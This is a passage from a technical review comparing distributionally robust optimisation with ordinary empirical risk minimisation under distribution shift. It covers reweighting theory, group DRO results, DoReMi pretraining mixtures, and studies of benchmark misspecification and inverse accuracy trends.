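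A more favourable result for DRO comes from Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*. They studied business decisions instead of classification, and measured cost. Let P be the training distribution, P′ the shifted one and W the Wasserstein distance. They prove upper bounds on how much worse a method's decision is under the shift than the best possible decision:

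ERM: L · W(P, P′) + error

DRO: L · (distance from P′ to the nearest distribution in 𝒬) + c(r) + error

L limits how fast the loss can change as the data move, and the error terms do not depend on the radius r of the ambiguity set 𝒬. A larger radius brings 𝒬 closer to P′, which shrinks the first term for DRO. But it also raises c(r), the price of preparing for shifts that never happen. DRO has the lower bound only when the first effect outweighs the second. (Even then, a lower bound of this kind doesn't guarantee a lower cost.)

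In Li and colleagues' first simulation, a shop orders two products before it knows the demand. Each unit short costs 3 for one product and 5 for the other, and each unsold unit costs 1. They shifted average demand in 500 random directions and gave DRO the size of the shift but not its direction. DRO ordered more of the product with the higher shortage cost. This saved a lot when demand for that product rose, but could increase costs when demand for the other rose. The savings were larger than the losses, and DRO's advantage over ERM grew with the size of the shift.

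In the second simulation, ten shops stocked up before demand rose. DRO was given the direction of the shift but not its size. When the assumed rise was too small, DRO generally still had lower costs than ERM, but when it was too large and stock was cheap, DRO ordered so much that it did substantially worse.

These results are costs rather than accuracies, so there is no accuracy line to compare them with. But the two-product simulation shows how much DRO can depend on prior knowledge. Li and colleagues restricted the ambiguity set to normal distributions with a different average demand, the same family that the actual shifts came from. They note that DRO over an unrestricted Wasserstein ball would have given the same decision as ERM for this problem.

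## When does a robust objective change what a model learns?

On most natural shifts, robust training left models close to the line that ordinary models follow. This may be because changing the objective hardly changed the resulting model. Theory gives conditions under which this happens, and they help explain why DRO works well in some experiments and has no effect in others.

### DRO as training on a reweighted dataset

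Słowik and Bottou (2021), in *Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias*, relate DRO to ordinary training on a dataset in which some groups count more than others. Write C_k(θ) for the expected loss on group k. Suppose that θ* is a local minimum of the DRO objective, which is the largest of the C_k(θ), and that every C_k is differentiable there. Then there are non-negative weights λ_k, summing to 1, for which

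Σ λ_k ∇C_k(θ*) = 0

The average loss on a dataset with proportions λ_k therefore has zero gradient at θ*, so gradient descent on that dataset would stay at θ* if it started there.

When θ minimizes the highest group loss, no small change in θ can lower the loss of every worst-off group at once, because that would lower the maximum too. Some weighted average of those groups' gradients must therefore be zero. For example, suppose a model has one parameter and two groups tie for the highest loss. If the loss has a slope of +3 for one group and −1 for the other, weights of 1/4 and 3/4 cancel the slopes.

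When the loss is convex in θ, a flat point is a global minimum, so θ* also minimises the reweighted average loss. For neural networks, the flat point might be a maximum. For example, if the two losses are tanh(1 + w) and tanh(1 − w), the larger loss is lowest at w = 0, but their average is highest there. Sagawa and colleagues construct a case with two examples in which DRO has a worst loss of 0.6, while every choice of fixed weights gives a model with a worst loss of 1.0.

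Such cases may matter little in practice. The usual DRO algorithms alternate between giving more weight to groups with high losses and taking a training step on the weighted loss. Słowik and Bottou show that these algorithms miss any DRO solution that isn't a minimum of the weighted loss. They also think large networks are unlikely to run into the problem, because their loss surfaces are nearly flat in most directions. They conclude that running such an algorithm is practically the same as ERM on a well-chosen mixture.

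Each weight λ_k applies to a group already in the training data. So if ordinary models stay on the line when those data are reweighted, models trained with DRO should stay on it too.

A similar theorem holds for infinite ambiguity sets, under a technical condition that images satisfy. For adversarial training, the equivalent dataset does add something new, because it contains images altered in the ways the researcher allows. This fits the earlier finding that adversarially trained networks were unusually consistent across neighbouring video frames but gained little on most other natural shifts.

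The choice of groups can also make DRO's results worse. Suppose one camera takes such poor pictures that no model does well on them. That camera then always has the highest loss, so DRO will lower it slightly even if the loss on other cameras rises a lot. Słowik and Bottou suggest subtracting a constant r_k from each group's loss before taking the maximum. A natural choice for r_k is the lowest loss the model could reach if it only had to handle group k. No DRO solution can do better than that on the group, so Słowik and Bottou advise against using DRO if these lowest losses are already unacceptable.

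### Models that fit every training example

If a network can fit every training example, reweighting may not change the final model at all. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) proves this for a broad class of methods that give each training example a weight, which can change at each step, and follow the gradient of the weighted loss. The class includes ERM, which keeps the weights equal, as well as CVaR, χ² DRO and group DRO, which keep moving weight towards examples or groups with high loss.

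The argument is easiest to follow for a linear model with squared loss and more parameters than training examples. With weights qᵢ and step size η, each training step changes θ by

−η Σᵢ qᵢ (θᵀxᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ

Whatever the example weights, each gradient step changes θ by a sum of multiples of the training inputs xᵢ, so the total change in θ since training began is also such a sum. If the n inputs are linearly independent, exactly one sum of this kind makes the model fit all n labels. Every method that brings the training loss to zero therefore ends at the same θ.

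For example, suppose there are two training examples, x₁ = (1, 0, 1) with label 3 and x₂ = (0, 1, 1) with label 0, and training starts from θ = 0. Gradient descent can only reach points of the form a·x₁ + b·x₂. Fitting the labels requires 2a + b = 3 and a + 2b = 0, so a = 2, b = −1 and θ = (2, −1, 1). Other parameters, such as (3, 0, 0), fit both examples equally well, but gradient descent can't reach them however the examples are weighted. Counting the second example a hundred times as heavily changes the path gradient descent takes, but it still converges to (2, −1, 1).

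Zhai and colleagues showed this by training a linear model with 784 parameters on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. ERM, importance weighting (which gives each group a fixed weight to balance the groups) and group DRO all converged to the same parameters.

The result also extends to very wide, fully connected networks. As the width grows, the reweighted network and the ERM network converge to the same prediction for any test input of bounded size, including OOD inputs. The proof requires the training examples' weights to converge to positive values, a small learning rate and unlimited training time. Two models with the same predictions have the same ID and OOD accuracy, so reweighting adds no effective robustness in this setting.

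Classification needs a separate argument, because the usual logistic loss only approaches zero as the parameters grow without limit. For linear models, the direction of θ still converges to that of the maximum-margin classifier, whatever the weighting. This classifier's boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training examples.

Penalising the squared ℓ2 distance of the parameters from their starting values can break the equivalence. The penalty can keep the model from fitting every training example, and the weights then influence which errors remain. But the penalty has to be strong. Zhai and colleagues prove that if the training loss of a wide network still falls below some small ε, its predictions differ from those of unpenalised ERM by at most order √ε. In the experiment with six digits, all three methods reached the same parameters with a penalty strength of 0.1, while a strength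 of 10 led them to different parameters and kept the training loss above zero.

These theorems describe an idealised case. Networks as wide as the proofs require behave almost like linear models with fixed features, whereas practical networks learn their features, and researchers often stop training them early. The theorems are also of little use for models that leave many training examples unfitted, as may have happened in some of the tabular comparisons, where labels are noisy. A result in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (Hu, Niu and colleagues, 2016) may be more relevant to such models. Minimising the worst-case error rate over a divergence ball yields the same classifier as minimising the ordinary error rate, unless the ball is so large that the worst-case error reaches 100%.

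### Group DRO with strong regularisation

Sagawa and colleagues tested both sides of this condition. They fine-tuned ResNet-50 networks on Waterbirds and on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which the task is to tell blond hair from dark. Gender is the spurious feature in CelebA, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. They trained networks with standard settings, with a much stronger ℓ2 penalty (10,000 times the default for Waterbirds and 1,000 times for CelebA), and with early stopping, which ends training before the network fits all the training data.

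| Dataset and training | Average accuracy, ERM | Average accuracy, group DRO | Worst-group accuracy, ERM | Worst-group accuracy, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, standard | 97.3% | 97.4% | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds, strong penalty | 95.7% | 96.6% | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Waterbirds, early stopping | 93.8% | 93.2% | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA, standard | 94.8% | 94.7% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| CelebA, strong penalty | 95.8% | 93.5% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
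| CelebA, early stopping | 94.6% | 91.8% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

With standard settings, both ERM and group DRO reached nearly perfect accuracy on every training group. On CelebA they also had identical worst-group accuracy on test images, as the theory would suggest. Waterbirds fits the theory less well, because group DRO's worst-group test accuracy was 17 points higher even though both networks classified every training image correctly. So in practice, a network trained with group DRO for a finite time can reach a different solution from ERM, even when it fits all the training data.

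Regularisation lowered ERM's worst-group accuracy and raised group DRO's. A network that can't fit every training example has to make some errors, and under ERM they fall in the small groups, where they barely affect the average. On Waterbirds with a strong penalty, worst-group *training* accuracy was 35.7% for ERM and 97.5% for group DRO. The penalty also reduced overfitting, so accuracy on new images was closer to training accuracy.

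The penalty didn't fully remove overfitting. In the penalised Waterbirds network, accuracy was 15.4 points lower on test images than on training images in the smallest group, but only 1.0 point lower in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the size of the group and C is a constant to tune. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 to the loss for the group of 56 waterbirds on land, and would add 0.03 for a group of 3,500 images. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, it raised worst-group accuracy by only about a point.

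Sagawa and colleagues found a smaller gain on MultiNLI, a language task in which a model predicts whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The spurious feature is a negation word such as "never", which is common in the contradictory pairs. A stronger ℓ2 penalty didn't help, but with early stopping, group DRO had a worst-group accuracy of 77.7%, against 66.0% for ERM.

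These gains are too large to be an artefact of lower average accuracy. If we treat the group on which standard ERM does worst on CelebA as the shifted data, early-stopped group DRO has a relative robustness of at least 47 points and loses 3 points of ID accuracy. Replacing about 6.7% of ERM's answers with coin flips would also lower its average accuracy from 94.8% to 91.8%, but its worst-group accuracy would be only 41.7%. There is no fitted baseline from which to calculate an exact effective robustness, but ERM still reached only 47.8% on the worst group when Sagawa and colleagues chose its penalty and stopping time to maximise accuracy on that group.

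Group DRO has an unusual advantage on these datasets because the group labels identify which feature will stop being reliable, and every test group has at least some training examples. In the Gaussian model of the linear trend, such labels provide information about the direction of the shift.

Sagawa and colleagues also trained networks by sampling every group equally often, a simpler method that uses the same information. In this experiment, they searched a wider range of settings for every method.

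| Worst-group accuracy | ERM | Equal sampling | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

On the two image datasets, equal sampling achieves more than four fifths of group DRO's gain over ERM. Most of that gain therefore seems to come from knowing the groups rather than from minimising the worst group's loss. On MultiNLI, equal sampling does slightly worse than ERM, apparently because it overemphasises the rarest group, whereas group DRO adjusts the group weights as the losses change.

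### A worst case over inputs only

Group labels are often unavailable. US lenders, for example, generally may not ask applicants about their race. CVaR doesn't need group labels, but it can focus on examples that are hard only because of noise. *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* (Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong, 2020) addresses this with a smaller ambiguity set, in which the distribution of inputs can change but the relation between inputs and labels stays fixed. Its objective is the highest average loss over all subpopulations that are defined by their inputs and make up at least a fraction α of the data.

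Suppose that half the inputs are type A, where noisy labels produce a loss of 0 half the time and 2 the other half. The rest are type B and always have a loss of 1.2. CVaR at 25% averages the loss over the worst quarter of examples, which are the type A examples with a loss of 2, so its value is 2. If subpopulations can depend only on the inputs, they can't separate these examples from the type A examples with a loss of 0, so type A has an average loss of 1. The worst subpopulation is then type B, where the model is consistently wrong and might improve.

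Most datasets have one label per input, so the average loss at each input is unknown. Duchi and colleagues assume that this average changes smoothly between similar inputs, and a constant L limits how fast. At L = 0 the method reduces to ERM, and as L grows it approaches DRO over inputs and labels together.

To test the covariate-only objective on a real distribution shift, they trained a linear model to predict quality ratings from the chemical properties of 1,500 red wines, then tested it on white wines. The covariate-only objective had a lower loss than both ERM and ordinary DRO, on the white wines overall and on their worst subgroups. The advantage held for values of L/ε from 0.1 to 300, where ε is another tuning constant.

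White wines are not a subpopulation of red wines, so the formal guarantee doesn't cover this shift. The objective helped anyway, perhaps because some white wines resemble the inputs on which a red-wine model is consistently wrong. A linear model with about a dozen inputs also can't fit 1,500 ratings exactly, so the objective can change what it learns. But the experiment compares prediction losses only on white wine, so it can't show whether the model did better there than its performance on red wine predicts.

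The same method was less impressive at predicting whether people convicted of a crime would reoffend. Duchi and colleagues split the test data into two groups by each of seven attributes, such as being female or Black, and recorded the higher of the two error rates. ERM's were mostly about 38%. Ordinary DRO raised these rates by 1 to 11 points. With the better of two settings of L, the covariate-only version lowered six of them by 1.1 to 2.6 points and raised the seventh by 0.4, with margins of error of around a point.

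These are small datasets and linear models. By assumption, a covariate-only set also leaves out concept shift, which was a large part of most natural shifts in Liu and colleagues' tabular data.

### Shifts that match the protection

Li and colleagues proved a bound that gives DRO the better guarantee when covering a shift lowers the bound by more than the extra caution raises it. But a better guarantee doesn't always mean a better decision. In one of their examples, someone chooses a number x between 0 and 1 and incurs a loss of |1 − xz|, where z was always 1 in the past. With a Wasserstein ball of radius r, the worst-case expected loss is 1 − (1 − r)x. For any r below 1, the best choice is x = 1, the same as for ERM. For r above 1, the best choice is x = 0, which ignores the data and gives a loss of 1 whatever z turns out to be.

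Whether a changed decision helps depends on the direction of the shift. Li and colleagues tested this in their two-product shop, where shortages cost more for product 2 than for product 1. Average demand starts at 50 for each product, and the shop has room for only 105 units, so extra stock of one product soon displaces the other. Average demand then rises by a distance of 16, mostly for one product. DRO receives a guess at this distance, between a third and four times the true value, but not the direction. For a given guess, it therefore favours product 2 whichever product becomes more popular.

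When demand rose mainly for product 2, the shop needed this protection. DRO could beat ERM even when the guess was much too small, though its results worsened when the guess was far too large. When demand rose mainly for product 1, DRO performed about the same as ERM for small guesses, at best slightly better, and did increasingly worse than ERM as the guess became too large.

When the overestimate is large, the ambiguity set contains the true distribution in both cases, but DRO still does worse than ERM when the demand is for product 1. Covering the real shift is not enough to guarantee an improvement. The best decision for the worst distribution in the set must also be close to the best decision for the real one. Labelled groups make this likely on Waterbirds, where the worst group in training is usually also the worst group in the test. Using a wide divergence or Wasserstein ball does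 not ensure it.

### Choosing pretraining data for language models

Language model developers have also used DRO to decide how much of each kind of text to train on. In *DoReMi*, Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023) run group DRO on a small model, then discard the model and keep the weights that DRO gave each kind of text. They then train a much larger model in the ordinary way on data mixed in those proportions. This uses the equivalence that Słowik and Bottou describe, because DRO serves only to reweight the dataset.

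The method starts by training a small reference model on default proportions. A second small model, the proxy, then minimises its worst excess loss over the domains, such as web pages, Wikipedia and computer code:

minimise over θ the maximum over α of Σ α_k [loss_k(θ) − loss_k(reference)]

The reference loss corresponds to the constant r_k in Słowik and Bottou's version of DRO. Without it, training would put the weight on whatever text is hardest to predict, even if no model could predict it better.

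At each step, the algorithm multiplies each domain's weight by the exponential of its excess loss, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. If two domains have equal weights and excess losses of 0.5 and 0.1, their new weights are about 60% and 40%. The algorithm also mixes in a tiny share of equal weights, which this example ignores. The final proportions are the average weights over the whole run.

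Xie and colleagues used models with 280 million parameters to choose the training data mixture for a model with 8 billion. Choosing the mixture took 8% as much computation as the main training run. On The Pile, a public collection with 22 domains, the share of one large web-text source rose from 11% to 61%, while the share of scientific papers from one preprint server fell from 10.5% to 0.4%. The resulting model's average accuracy on five language tasks was 6.5 points higher than that of a model trained on the default proportions, and it reached that model's final accuracy after 75,000 training steps instead of 200,000.

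The new model also predicted text better in all 22 domains, including those with reduced shares of the training data. Xie and colleagues suggest that models need few examples to learn either very predictable or very random text, so extra training on other text can benefit every domain. Unlike the image classifiers in Zhai and colleagues' theory, language models usually train on each text only once during pretraining and don't reach zero loss, so the domain proportions can affect what they learn.

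The gain depends on the starting proportions. The Pile's defaults were a rule of thumb. On another collection with eight domains, one round of the method did about as well as equal proportions, and a second round matched proportions that other researchers had tuned on the test tasks. The chosen weights were also unstable. Those from a proxy with a billion parameters favoured a different web-text source than those from the smaller proxy, although both proxies used the same data.

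*Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) reports that when a model trains on each text only once, the losses are noisy and the weights can swing widely, so the algorithm may have to process much of the collection before the mixture settles. *A Survey of LLM × DATA* (2025) describes mixtures chosen with DRO as possibly sub-optimal but low in uncertainty.

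Other recent methods choose proportions to suit particular tasks. *Optimizing Pre-Training Data Mixtures with Mixtures of Data Expert Models* (2025) minimises a loss on held-out text and on examples relevant to the target tasks. Its mixtures had higher average accuracy than those of earlier methods, and its full-scale comparison included DoReMi. *Nemotron-CLIMB* (2025) tunes its mixture on validation data from three reasoning tasks. Some methods still use group robustness. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) lists GRAPE, a 2025 method that chooses a group-robust mixture for several target tasks.

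These comparisons show that a different mixture can make a better language model for the same amount of training, but they don't measure effective robustness. The better model could simply be further along the same trend line. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that changing the pretraining data shifts the relation between losses on different text, so a new mixture might also move a model off that line. Testing this would require measuring in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy for each model in a baseline set trained on the original mixture.

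## Do the benchmarks give robust training a fair test?

Group DRO did well on Waterbirds and CelebA, where the test groups break the link between a spurious feature and the label. On most natural shifts, robust training made little difference. It may not help much with such shifts, or those benchmarks may not contain the kind of shift it guards against. In the second case, a model that ignored every spurious feature would score no better than one that used them all.

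In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue for the second explanation. They see a clean linear trend as a sign of a weak test.

### When it pays to ignore a feature

Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) illustrates the argument with a model for detecting collapsed lungs on X-rays. The model had learned to look for chest tubes, which doctors insert after the diagnosis, so it could miss the disease in untreated patients. Testing it on X-rays from another hospital would not reveal this if tubes were just as common among that hospital's patients. A model that ignored tubes would look worse on that test, because it would lack a useful clue.

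Salaudeen and colleagues call a benchmark misspecified if models that use every correlation in the training data still generalise well to its OOD data. According to a 2024 workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, a benchmark is a useful test only if the correlation between the non-causal features and the label reverses in the OOD data, or the signal-to-noise ratio of those features falls far enough.

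A small example shows how far is far enough. Suppose the label y is +1 or −1, and a model predicts it from the sign of a weighted sum of two features. The core feature is y plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. The spurious feature is a·y plus independent noise of the same size, with a = 1 in the training data. If the core feature has a weight of 1 and the spurious one a weight of w, the model's accuracy is

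Φ((1 + w·a) / √(1 + w²))

| Weight on spurious feature | ID accuracy (a = 1) | Feature at half strength (a = 0.5) | Feature at a fifth (a = 0.2) | Feature reversed (a = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 0.5 | 91.0% | 86.8% | 83.7% | 67.3% |
| 1 | 92.1% | 85.6% | 80.2% | 50.0% |

With the feature at half strength, the model that ignores it does worst of the three. Ignoring the feature beats giving it a weight of 1, the best weight on ID data, only when a falls below about 0.41. A robust objective that completely removed the spurious feature would therefore do worse than ERM on a benchmark with the milder shift.

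Salaudeen and colleagues derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to expose a model's reliance on spurious features, and show that a benchmark with a linear trend doesn't meet them. They then audit image datasets from WILDS and DomainBed, another widely used suite, and find that most have a linear trend and only a few are well specified. For new benchmarks, they recommend looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic.

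An influential paper, *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020), found that carefully implemented ERM was as good as the best specialised methods across DomainBed's seven datasets. If most of those datasets lack a harmful shift, one would expect this result even if some of the specialised methods worked as intended.

However, the argument doesn't overturn the earlier findings about natural shifts. A benchmark can be a poor test of robustness to spurious features and still be a good sample of the shifts that users meet. For example, testing whether DRO helps with photographs from new cameras requires photographs from new cameras, whether or not the change of camera breaks a shortcut. A benchmark also isn't necessarily well specified just because it lacks a linear trend between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy. Gaussian noise weakened the trend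 on CIFAR-10, and a test set from only ten slides may have weakened it on Camelyon17. Neither effect requires a correlation to reverse.

The training data matter too, because a method needs some evidence about which feature to ignore. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) tests several baseline methods on handwritten digits whose colour is correlated with the label, with a strength and direction that vary by domain. After training on domains at +90% and +80%, the methods had poor accuracy at −90%, where the correlation is reversed. Group DRO would have the same difficulty, since colour predicts the label in every mixture of the two training domains. Adding a training domain at −80% brought the baselines' accuracy in the worst domain much closer to their typical accuracy. The choice of training domains can therefore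 make a benchmark too hard for any method, or so easy that no special method is needed.

### Trends that slope downwards

If a shift reverses a useful correlation, better ID accuracy may come with worse OOD accuracy. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) looked for this pattern in Camelyon17. They took ten DenseNets that differed only in their training seed, froze everything except the last layer, and retrained that layer with ten new seeds for one to ten passes through the data. Among the models from any one network, OOD accuracy nearly always fell as ID accuracy rose, though ID accuracy varied little.

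To cover a wider range, they also trained last layers in sets of 24, with an extra penalty for relying on the same features:

loss = classification loss + λ Σ ∇gᵢ · ∇gⱼ, summed over training images and pairs of models

Here ∇gᵢ is the gradient of model i's largest output with respect to the frozen features. The product for a pair is large when both models respond to the same features, so training pushes them to respond to different ones. Among these more varied models, OOD accuracy first rose with ID accuracy and then fell.

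Such patterns are easy to miss. When Teney and colleagues kept only the ordinary models trained for ten passes and plotted all ten networks together, they saw a vertical line instead, as an earlier large study had. They also tested ERM and several simple variants on five other datasets, recording both accuracies after every pass. Four of the five showed an inverse pattern to some extent, and the trade-off was clear on Waterbirds and on a dataset whose shift occurs over time.

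Some methods overcome the trade-off. On Camelyon17, the best published methods use extra knowledge about the task and exceed both the highest ID accuracy and the highest OOD accuracy in these experiments. Still, the trade-off is a problem when researchers keep the settings with the highest ID accuracy, as Gardner and colleagues did for every method in TableShift. If some DRO setting had raised OOD accuracy but lowered ID accuracy, they would have discarded it.

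The rule is justified in practice because a user without labelled OOD data has little other basis for choosing settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz even regard a method as incomplete without a way to choose its settings. But a comparison that uses the rule tests DRO and the rule together, so a poor result could be due to either.

Effective robustness is also harder to interpret on a downward trend. Suppose ordinary models with 95% ID accuracy have 60% OOD accuracy, and those with 90% ID accuracy have 70% OOD accuracy. If a robust objective moves a model from the first point to the second, its relative robustness τ is +10 points, but its effective robustness ρ is zero. The zero is right in one sense, since an ordinary model with 90% ID accuracy has the same OOD accuracy. But few people would choose that ordinary model if they could see only its ID accuracy. On a downward trend, OOD accuracy and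 τ are therefore more informative about a robust objective than ρ alone.

### Memorised label errors

In experiments by Sanyal and colleagues, spurious features alone did not make OOD accuracy fall as ID accuracy rose. They trained small networks to tell whether a coloured digit was below five, until the networks fitted every training label. Colour partly predicted the answer, but less so in the OOD data, where all the labels were correct. ID and OOD accuracy rose together when the training labels had little noise, but OOD accuracy fell as ID accuracy rose when they had a lot. The upward trend without noise is consistent with the two-feature example, where a weakened spurious feature could still be worth using.

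The same thing happened with more than 400 pretrained networks on satellite images. The researchers made the region of the world predictive of the label and added label noise with a probability of 0.5. Networks that fitted all the noisy labels showed an inverse trend. Early stopping, stronger regularisation or a narrower design kept other networks from fitting them all, and the trend among those networks was upward, though weaker than with clean labels.

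The features that determine the correct label can't explain a wrong one, so a model has to memorise wrong labels with the help of irrelevant features. A shift in those features can then flip predictions that used to be correct. Sanyal and colleagues prove this for a linear classifier that gives weight to k irrelevant features. The sizes of these weights lie between m and M. The number γ measures how strongly the average shift pushes against the weights, σ bounds the random variation in each coordinate of the shift, and C is the classifier's highest score on any example. If C is at most k·m·γ, the probability that the shift flips a positive prediction is at least

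1 − exp(−Γ), where Γ = k (mγ − C/k)² / (2σ²M²)

With m = M = σ = 1, γ = 0.5 and C = 10, the bound is zero for 20 irrelevant features, 71% for 40 and over 99.9% for 100. More data can make this worse, because a larger noisy dataset contains more wrong labels to memorise. In simulations with label noise, larger datasets raised ID accuracy and lowered OOD accuracy.

A benchmark of this kind would not necessarily favour DRO. DRO over a divergence ball gives mislabelled examples extra weight, so it might memorise them sooner. If memorised errors cause a downward trend, cleaner labels or early stopping would be a more direct remedy.

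### Searching for subsets where better models do worse

An upward trend across a whole test set can hide a downward trend on part of it. OODSelect, a search method that Salaudeen and colleagues presented later in 2025, looks for such parts. For each dataset, they first trained between 710 and 4,200 models on the same ID data, with different architectures, pretraining and settings, and recorded which models classified each OOD example correctly.

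OODSelect then gives each OOD example a selection weight sᵢ between 0 and 1, and adjusts the weights by gradient descent to minimise

corr(ID accuracy, accuracy on the selected examples) + λ (S − Σ sᵢ)²

The correlation is calculated across models, with both accuracies on the probit scale. The second term keeps the number of selected examples close to a target S. Salaudeen and colleagues chose the examples using 60% of the models, tuned the search on another 20%, and computed the final correlations on the remaining 20%.

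They count a correlation of −0.3 or below as an inverse trend. For the largest subsets that they list as meeting this threshold, the detailed results are as follows:

| OOD data | Correlation, all examples | Size of subset | Correlation on subset | Rank correlation on subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from another hospital | 0.85 | 55,000 (77%) | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| Online comments (CivilComments) | 0.98 | 25,000 (47%) | −0.96 | −0.73 |
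| Camelyon17, one unseen hospital | 0.80 | 60,000 (41%) | −0.62 | +0.28 |
| Camelyon17, a second unseen hospital | 0.99 | 35,000 (27%) | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Photographs from another collection (VLCS) | 0.95 | 800 (30%) | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Wildlife at another location (Terra Incognita) | 0.89 | 1,500 (25%) | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| Sketches of objects (PACS) | 0.81 | 250 (6%) | −0.30 | +0.35 |

Smaller subsets often have stronger inverse trends. On Terra Incognita, the correlation is −0.77 for 1,000 selected images. For the chest X-rays, a plot shows correlations of 0.86 overall and −0.60 on 55,000 images. The detailed results list −0.46 for a subset of that size, but the discrepancy matters little because the correlation on 50,000 images is −0.83.

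Rank correlation uses only the order of the models, so a few extreme models can't dominate it. Salaudeen and colleagues say that their conclusions don't change when they use it. That is true for the X-rays and the comments, but the sign changes for the first Camelyon17 hospital and for PACS, and the value for 1,000 Terra Incognita images is only −0.22, with a standard error of 0.18. A few unusual models may explain the inverse trend in those cases.

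### Can one always find a bad subset?

With thousands of images to choose from, a search could pick out those that the better models got wrong by chance. Testing on separate models is the best check for this, since one set of models' chance errors would not recur in another. The inverse trend on X-rays also persisted, though more weakly, when the models used for selection and testing came from different architecture families, so quirks shared by near-identical networks don't fully explain it.

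Salaudeen and colleagues also compared the OODSelect subsets with two other kinds of subset of the same size. Random subsets mostly kept the positive correlation of the full data, which shows that taking a subset alone does not reverse the trend. Small subsets of the most often misclassified images mostly had correlations near zero, which the researchers take as evidence that OODSelect is not just finding difficult or mislabelled images.

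This second control is weaker than it looks, because if every model gets every image in a subset wrong, accuracy is zero for all of them and can't correlate with anything. The larger subsets of misclassified X-rays did show an inverse trend, with a correlation of −0.44 at 7,500 images.

Wrong or inconsistent labels could produce such a trend without any spurious feature. In a two-class task, a better model is less likely to agree with a wrong label, so it scores lower on mislabelled images. The X-ray collections also followed different annotation guidelines. Where the OOD hospital's rule for "no finding" differs from the training hospitals' rule, which would be a concept shift, a model that has learned the training rule better will score worse.

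One result suggests that wrong labels don't fully explain the inverse trend. If they did, vision-language models with better zero-shot ID accuracy should do worse on the selected images. Instead, their accuracy on these images rose with ID accuracy, with correlations from 0.62 to 1.00. Salaudeen and colleagues caution against treating this as evidence of robustness, because both sets of images may be unfamiliar to these models, or both may have been in their training data.

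The size of a subset can also mislead. Suppose accuracy on 10,000 images falls as ID accuracy rises, and every model classifies another 45,000 correctly. The correlation between raw accuracies is the same for all 55,000 images as for the first 10,000, because the extra images add the same number of correct answers to every model's total. So the X-ray result doesn't mean that better models do worse on 77% of the images individually. A correlation also doesn't measure the size of the loss, since it can be close to −1 even when accuracy falls consistently by only half a point.

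Another limitation is that the separate test uses new models but the same images. Predicting where future models will fail requires a description of the selected images. For the X-rays, 68% of the subset had a condition in the category "Pleural Other", compared with 61% of the full OOD set. The proportions of some demographic groups also differed, but these differences are all modest. For the photographs, automatically generated descriptions included "frost" and "motion blur", but the researchers found this approach inconsistent.

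Salaudeen and colleagues don't report training any model with a robust objective, so their experiments don't show whether DRO would do better on these subsets. They released the subsets and recommend developing methods that improve both average and subset accuracy. A useful comparison would train DRO and ERM on the same ID data and measure their accuracy on subsets selected without using either model. If DRO didn't beat ERM, the result would still be hard to interpret until someone had checked the subsets' labels.

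### Lines made by collapsed models

A trend can also come from models that have learned almost nothing. In *Data Curation Matters*, Mattioli, Ait-Hadichou and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict whether people in five US states and Puerto Rico earned more than $50,000 a year. They trained the models on the original census records and on text embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model produces from each record once it has been rewritten as a sentence. Across 4,615 model configurations, models trained on embeddings often collapsed, predicting the same class for everyone or nearly everyone.

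A collapsed model's accuracy is the share of people in the class it predicts. If 60% of people in the training state and 90% in the test state earn $50,000 or less, every model that always predicts "$50,000 or less" has an ID accuracy of 60% and an OOD accuracy of 90%. Suppose there are 50 such models, plus 100 working models scattered around 80% ID accuracy and 70% OOD accuracy. If the working models' two accuracies are uncorrelated and each have a standard deviation of 1 point, R² is zero for the working models but about 0.985 for all 150 models together.

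The line in this example slopes downwards, so a reader might mistake it for the effect of a spurious feature. With different class shares, it could slope upwards and look like an ordinary baseline. Either way, the line would not help predict the OOD accuracy of a working model, and a DRO model's distance from it would mean little. The four identical results on TableShift's loan task suggest that something similar can happen without text embeddings.

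The problem is easy to detect. Mattioli and colleagues count how often each model predicts each class and plot macro F1, which can't exceed 50% for a two-class model that never predicts one of the classes. They chose their examples to illustrate the problem, so the study doesn't show how common it is.

### Does success on one shift predict success on another?

Even a benchmark with a suitable shift tests only that shift. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) studied whether robustness on one test set carries over to another. They fine-tuned language models from the OPT and OLMo2 families, with 2.7 to 32 billion parameters, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained each model on up to 128 examples from either MNLI or SNLI and tested it on seven other datasets at several points during training.

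For each OOD test set, they calculated the effective robustness of every checkpoint, using a baseline curve fitted to checkpoints of the same model. They then correlated these values between pairs of test sets. If some checkpoints were more robust in general, most correlations would be positive. They found no overall pattern. The same pair of test sets could have a positive correlation for one model and a negative one for another, and the correlations were no stronger in larger models.

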